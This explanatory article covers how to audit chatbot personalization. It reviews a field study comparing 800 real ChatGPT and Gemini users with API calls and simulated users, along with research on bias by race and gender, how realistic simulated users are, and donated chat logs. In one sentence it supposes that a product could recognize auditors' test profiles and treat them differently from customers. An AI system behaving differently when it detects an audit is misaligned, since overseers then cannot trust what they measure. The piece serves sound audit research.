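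This experiment needs many accounts. Detecting the 14-point difference would take about 110 independent answers in each of the four groups, and detecting the 10-point effect of the setting would take about 390 in each, because the estimate of that effect includes the noise from all four groups. If answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.02, the auditor needs 27 accounts in each group, or 108 in total, and must hold 1,080 chats just to create the histories.

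Temporary chats could halve the number of accounts an audit needs. Each account would ask every question twice at the same moment, once in a personalized temporary chat and once in an unpersonalized one. Any lasting difference between accounts, such as one having a more cautious version of the model, would then affect both answers and largely cancel out when they are compared. The accounts should have no custom instructions or plugins, since the unpersonalized mode turns those off as well. The auditor should also repeat some questions in regular chats, in case ChatGPT treats temporary ones differently.

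## Do simulated users get the answers real users get?

An auditor who plants ten everyday chats in a new account is guessing what real accounts contain. On Google Search, invented histories had no measurable effect, yet real users' results differed from a fresh account's, so the invented histories missed something. The main comparison of real and simulated chatbot users is a field study from spring 2025. Real users got far more varied answers than the same models gave through the API, and some simulated users' answers varied even more than real users' answers did. But each person asked each question only once, so the study can't show how much of the variety came from personalization.

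### Eight hundred people and 13 questions

Angelina Wang and several co-authors reported the study in two papers. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared real accounts with API calls and puppets. *Personalization Double Binds* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues) looked for differences between demographic groups. Their samples, recruitment methods, 13 questions and survey wording all match, so they almost certainly describe the same 800 people, though neither paper explicitly states that they share data.

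The team recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each question into a new chat and copied the answer into a survey. The ChatGPT users followed a link that selected GPT-4o mini, and the Gemini users had Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models.

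Nine questions were requests for five recommendations each, on subjects such as movies, restaurants, credit cards and companies the user might like. The other four came from benchmarks of medical knowledge and ethics. The team picked those four because the API already gave varying answers to them, so the results on them are weak evidence about benchmark questions in general.

The team also sent the questions through the API, first with no user information and then with three kinds of simulated user. The preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* explains how the team built the simulated users.

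| Simulated user | What the model read before the question |
|---|---|
| Random history | A conversation of more than four turns from the public WildChat collection |
| Relevant history | One of the 100 WildChat conversations most similar to the question |
| Written profile | A one-line description, such as a mayor who wants better public health in the village, and five statements such as "I have eight grandchildren" |

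Each of these puppets was a block of text at the start of an API request. They had no accounts and were much simpler than the puppets that search auditors log in to Google.

### Tesla for 93% or 35%

Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers about which companies the user might like, but in 35% of the answers real users received. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured variety in three ways, using 100 answers from each source. They counted the different items recommended, calculated how often the five most popular items appeared, and computed the entropy:

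H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of all 500 recommendations. If all 100 answers list the same five companies, H is ln 5, or 1.61. If all 500 recommendations are different, H is ln 500, or 6.21. By all three measures, real users' answers were more varied than the API's on all nine questions. They were also more varied than the answers from both kinds of history puppet. Only the written profiles produced answers as varied as real users' answers, and they tended to be more varied.

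The entropy describes the whole collection of answers, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that personalizes its answers from one that varies them at random. For example, 35% of answers would name Tesla if every user had the same 35% chance of seeing it, which involves no personalization. The figure would also be 35% if the chatbot personalized completely, so that 35% of users always saw Tesla and the rest never did. Asking every user twice would separate the two cases, because about 12% of users would see Tesla both times in the first case and 35% would in the second.

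A similar problem affects the team's test of benchmark scores. On 514 questions from the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4o mini's scores had a wider range across ten simulated users with random histories than across ten plain API runs. On 23% of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that had not appeared in the API runs. Some of those new answers must be noise, because an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten runs and present in a second set. Another ten API runs would have shown how many new answers to expect from noise alone. The evidence is better for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where every simulated user scored below the lowest API run.

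### What else differed between the people and the API?

The real users asked in a chat window and the simulated ones went through the API, so the gap between their answers includes the effect of everything the product adds, such as its system prompt. Earlier comparisons had already found that answers were less stable in the chat window. Real users also connected from different places. Excluding answers that listed only chain restaurants, participants said the suggested restaurants were near them in 59% of cases on ChatGPT and 81% on Gemini. A bare API request doesn't include the user's location, so some of the variety in restaurants comes from localization.

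The survey itself may have changed the information available to the chatbots, making their answers more personalized than the ones participants normally get. Participants were told to turn personalization on, and ChatGPT users were invited to fill in their custom instructions. Most of the ChatGPT users (68%) had not known that the memory feature existed.

Some participants also broke the rules. The team checked 50 links to participants' chats. Only 32 worked and showed the right question, and four of those also showed earlier messages in the same chat. Wang, Ho and Koyejo write that this does not affect their main conclusions, which don't assume that a person's answers are independent of each other. But carry-over from one question to the next could still add variation in the answers that is unrelated to who is asking.

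Half of the 1,606 people who began the survey did not finish it. Some were reluctant to create or log in to an account. Those who finished may have been unusually comfortable with chatbots, and may have had more information in their accounts for a chatbot to use.

### Few differences by race or gender

For the group comparison, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues left out the restaurant question and preregistered 22 hypotheses about the other 12. They counted how often each group received each item and compared the two sets of counts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then ran a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles of the group labels.

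Most differences were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and different California neighborhoods in which to buy a house. The cards it recommended to women tended to have slightly lower annual fees, and the neighborhoods slightly lower household incomes. The gaps were small, and the team calls this evidence preliminary, but US law restricts discrimination in lending and housing.

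"Little personalization" here means no large differences. With only 200 men and 200 women on each chatbot, the study would probably miss a gap of three or four percentage points in how often an item appeared.

The same paper reports that both chatbots personalize more than users want on most subjects. It measures personalization as the average share of recommendations outside the five most common ones, so random variation counts as personalization. A chatbot that picked five companies at random from a list of ten would score 50% even if it had no information about its users.

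### Do simulated identities exaggerate bias?

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues argue that synthetic studies misrepresent how much personalization occurs in practice. To show this, they tested the same models with two methods from earlier research. One introduces the user with a typical name. The other, from *Stereotype or Personalization?* by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, adds a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the question.

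The added sentence strongly affected the recommendations. GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and to 6% of the White ones. It recommended *Little Women* to all the women and none of the men. In the field study, by contrast, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 users, 200 of whom were Black.

This is convincing evidence that the simulated figures do not describe typical users, but they may still be accurate for users who mention their race. A person who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" has more or less asked for an answer that takes race into account, while a real account may contain nothing about race. Kantharuban and colleagues also found stereotyped recommendations when users revealed their identity only through unintended cues, so the explicit request can't fully explain the difference. Real accounts may contain fewer such cues,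 or the model may ignore them because of the product's own instructions.

The direction of the error therefore depends on how users are simulated. API calls without a user produced too little variety, and API calls with a stated identity produced too much difference between groups.

### The right amount of variety for the wrong people

Written profiles came closest to real users in the variety of their answers, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo call them a promising direction if their distribution can be matched to that of real users. But answers can be equally varied without being similar. A profile that describes a village mayor pushes the model toward unusual answers, and a quirk of the chat product might do the same for real users, yet the two sets of answers could have nothing in common.

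When asked about dating apps, GPT-4o mini never suggested specialized ones through the API. In the chat window, it recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 of the real participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues took the appearance of specialized apps as a sign of at least minimal personalization. But a difference between the API and the chat product explains the Grindr recommendations at least as well, since so few went to the app's intended users.

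A stricter test would match each simulated user to a real person. The team already had some of the data for this, because 78 of the ChatGPT participants shared their saved memories. An auditor could give the model each person's memories and custom instructions, ask the nine recommendation questions, and count how many items the puppet's lists share with that person's lists and with everyone else's. If a puppet shared, on average, 2.9 of five items with its own person and 2.4 with other people, the difference would be evidence that it imitates that individual. If both figures were 2.4, the puppets could still reproduce the overall variety of answers, but they couldn't be used to predict who gets which answer.

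### Asking with personalization on and off

To measure how much personalization affects real users, an auditor could have each participant ask the same question four times on ChatGPT. Two of the chats would be personalized temporary chats and two unpersonalized ones, in random order. The account, the city and the product stay the same throughout. These are invented results for the question about companies:

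| Personalization | Answers that name Tesla | People who see Tesla both times |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 26% |
| On | 35% | 23% |

If p is a person's chance of seeing Tesla in any one answer, the share of people who see it both times is:

E[p²] = (average of p)² + variance of p

With personalization off, the average is 50% and its square is 25%, so the variance is 0.01 and people's chances of getting Tesla have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. City or an A/B test might explain that much. With personalization on, the average falls to 35% and its square to about 12%, so the variance is about 0.11 and the standard deviation is 33 points. Personalization therefore makes some people much more likely to get Tesla than others, as well as lowering the average by 15 points. The larger fall, from 93% in the API to 50%, would come from the chat product and the user's location.

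In pilot tests for the 2025 study, people dropped out when the survey had more than 13 questions. An auditor who asks each question four times can therefore ask each person only three different questions. If the auditor divided the nine recommendation questions among 400 people, about 133 would answer each one.

Participants could also judge whether personalization helped by rating the answers without knowing which were personalized. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) collected 1,101 such judgments of answers written with facts about a user. In 54.6% of cases, people rated the personalized answer no better than a generic one, while language models acting as judges gave inflated ratings. However, the raters were working from other people's conversations, and someone judging advice meant for them would know better whether it fits.

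### Simulated users talk too much

The field study gave real and simulated users the same questions. Many newer audits instead have a language model write the user's messages, and several studies from 2026 have compared such messages with messages from real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer with the same chatbot across 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulated customers immediately volunteered details such as an order number and rarely complained when the chatbot made a mistake. The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The people were also playing a role, so real customers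 might differ even more from the simulated ones.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. The suited persona also made the pattern of personal disclosures less realistic for all three models tested both ways. Auditors who write more detailed personas may therefore get simulated users who are less like real ones.

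UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closer on most measures, but its training data came from one of the two collections used in the test. More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users, and instructions may not make them more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

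Simulated users differ from real ones even in single messages. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real messages with a model's reconstruction of each. A language model scored both for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63% of pairs, and the reconstruction scored higher in 12%.

These habits can make an audit overstate or understate how differently a chatbot treats its users. A simulated user who discloses everything at once gives the chatbot more information to personalize its answers than a real person would. But simulated users also write alike, which could hide differences in how a chatbot treats people who write differently.

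Invented histories are also easier for a chatbot to summarize. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts about users from real and synthetic conversations, and people judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. Many were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". A chatbot's memory of a puppet with an invented history may therefore be more accurate than its memory of a real user, so an audit could miss errors that real users encounter.

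Checking that a simulated user follows its script does not show whether it gets the answers a real user would. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 models with simulated users, and on average 95.7% of the audited conversations passed a check of whether the user stayed in character and kept to the facts. Deng, Li and colleagues, who wrote the paper, caution that such checks do not establish that the users behave like people.

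### Donated conversations

Auditors can ask people for their real histories instead of inventing them, as Dash and colleagues did with the memories that ChatGPT users had obtained under the GDPR.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people this way, paying each $5 for the conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and other files. The donations differ greatly from WildChat, the source of the field study's history puppets. About 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation. The team therefore compared its donors with 300 of WildChat's heaviest users:

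| Average | WildChat's heavy users | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days between first and last use | 333 | 714 |

WildChat's users also knew that their chats would become public, which may have affected what they wrote. Donors, by contrast, had their conversations before anyone asked them to share them.

Donors are not typical users either. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and just four of the 300 were 65 or older. Payment also affects who takes part. In the 2025 field study, 21% of the ChatGPT users with saved memories shared them without payment, and 44% did so when offered 40 cents. The people who refused may have had the most sensitive memories, and those memories could also change answers the most.

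Researchers can collect donated chat logs well beyond the United States and Europe. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria exported from ChatGPT. It examines the health information that such logs can expose, and this risk is the main argument against collecting them casually.

Donated conversations alone cannot show personalization, because every donor asked different questions. An auditor could load the histories into puppets and ask them all the same question, but the copies may lack data that the company stores but doesn't show users. The auditor would also need each donor's specific consent to upload their private chats to the company under another account. The most useful donors would be those willing to ask the test questions in their own accounts too, so that the auditor could compare the answers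 they get with those given to the puppets carrying their histories.

### Test profiles from the companies

Wang, Ho and Koyejo want AI companies to explain how personalization works and to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution. A company could supply thousands of profiles in the format its product uses, including stored information that users never see, so auditors would not have to hold a thousand chats to create a hundred histories.

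The company under audit would choose the test users, and it might leave out unusual people by accident. Anonymization might also remove the details that affect answers most. If the product could recognize the test profiles, it could treat them differently from customers. Researchers would need to compare a sample of the profiles' answers with real users' answers to the same questions, in the same product, with personalization on and off.

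The 2025 field data can't serve as that check for current chatbots. The study used older models, and ChatGPT's personalization then relied mainly on a short list of saved memories. ChatGPT can now also draw on past chats. Each major change to the memory system would require a new sample of real users, though a few hundred people and a handful of questions might be enough to show whether the simulated profiles still resemble real users.
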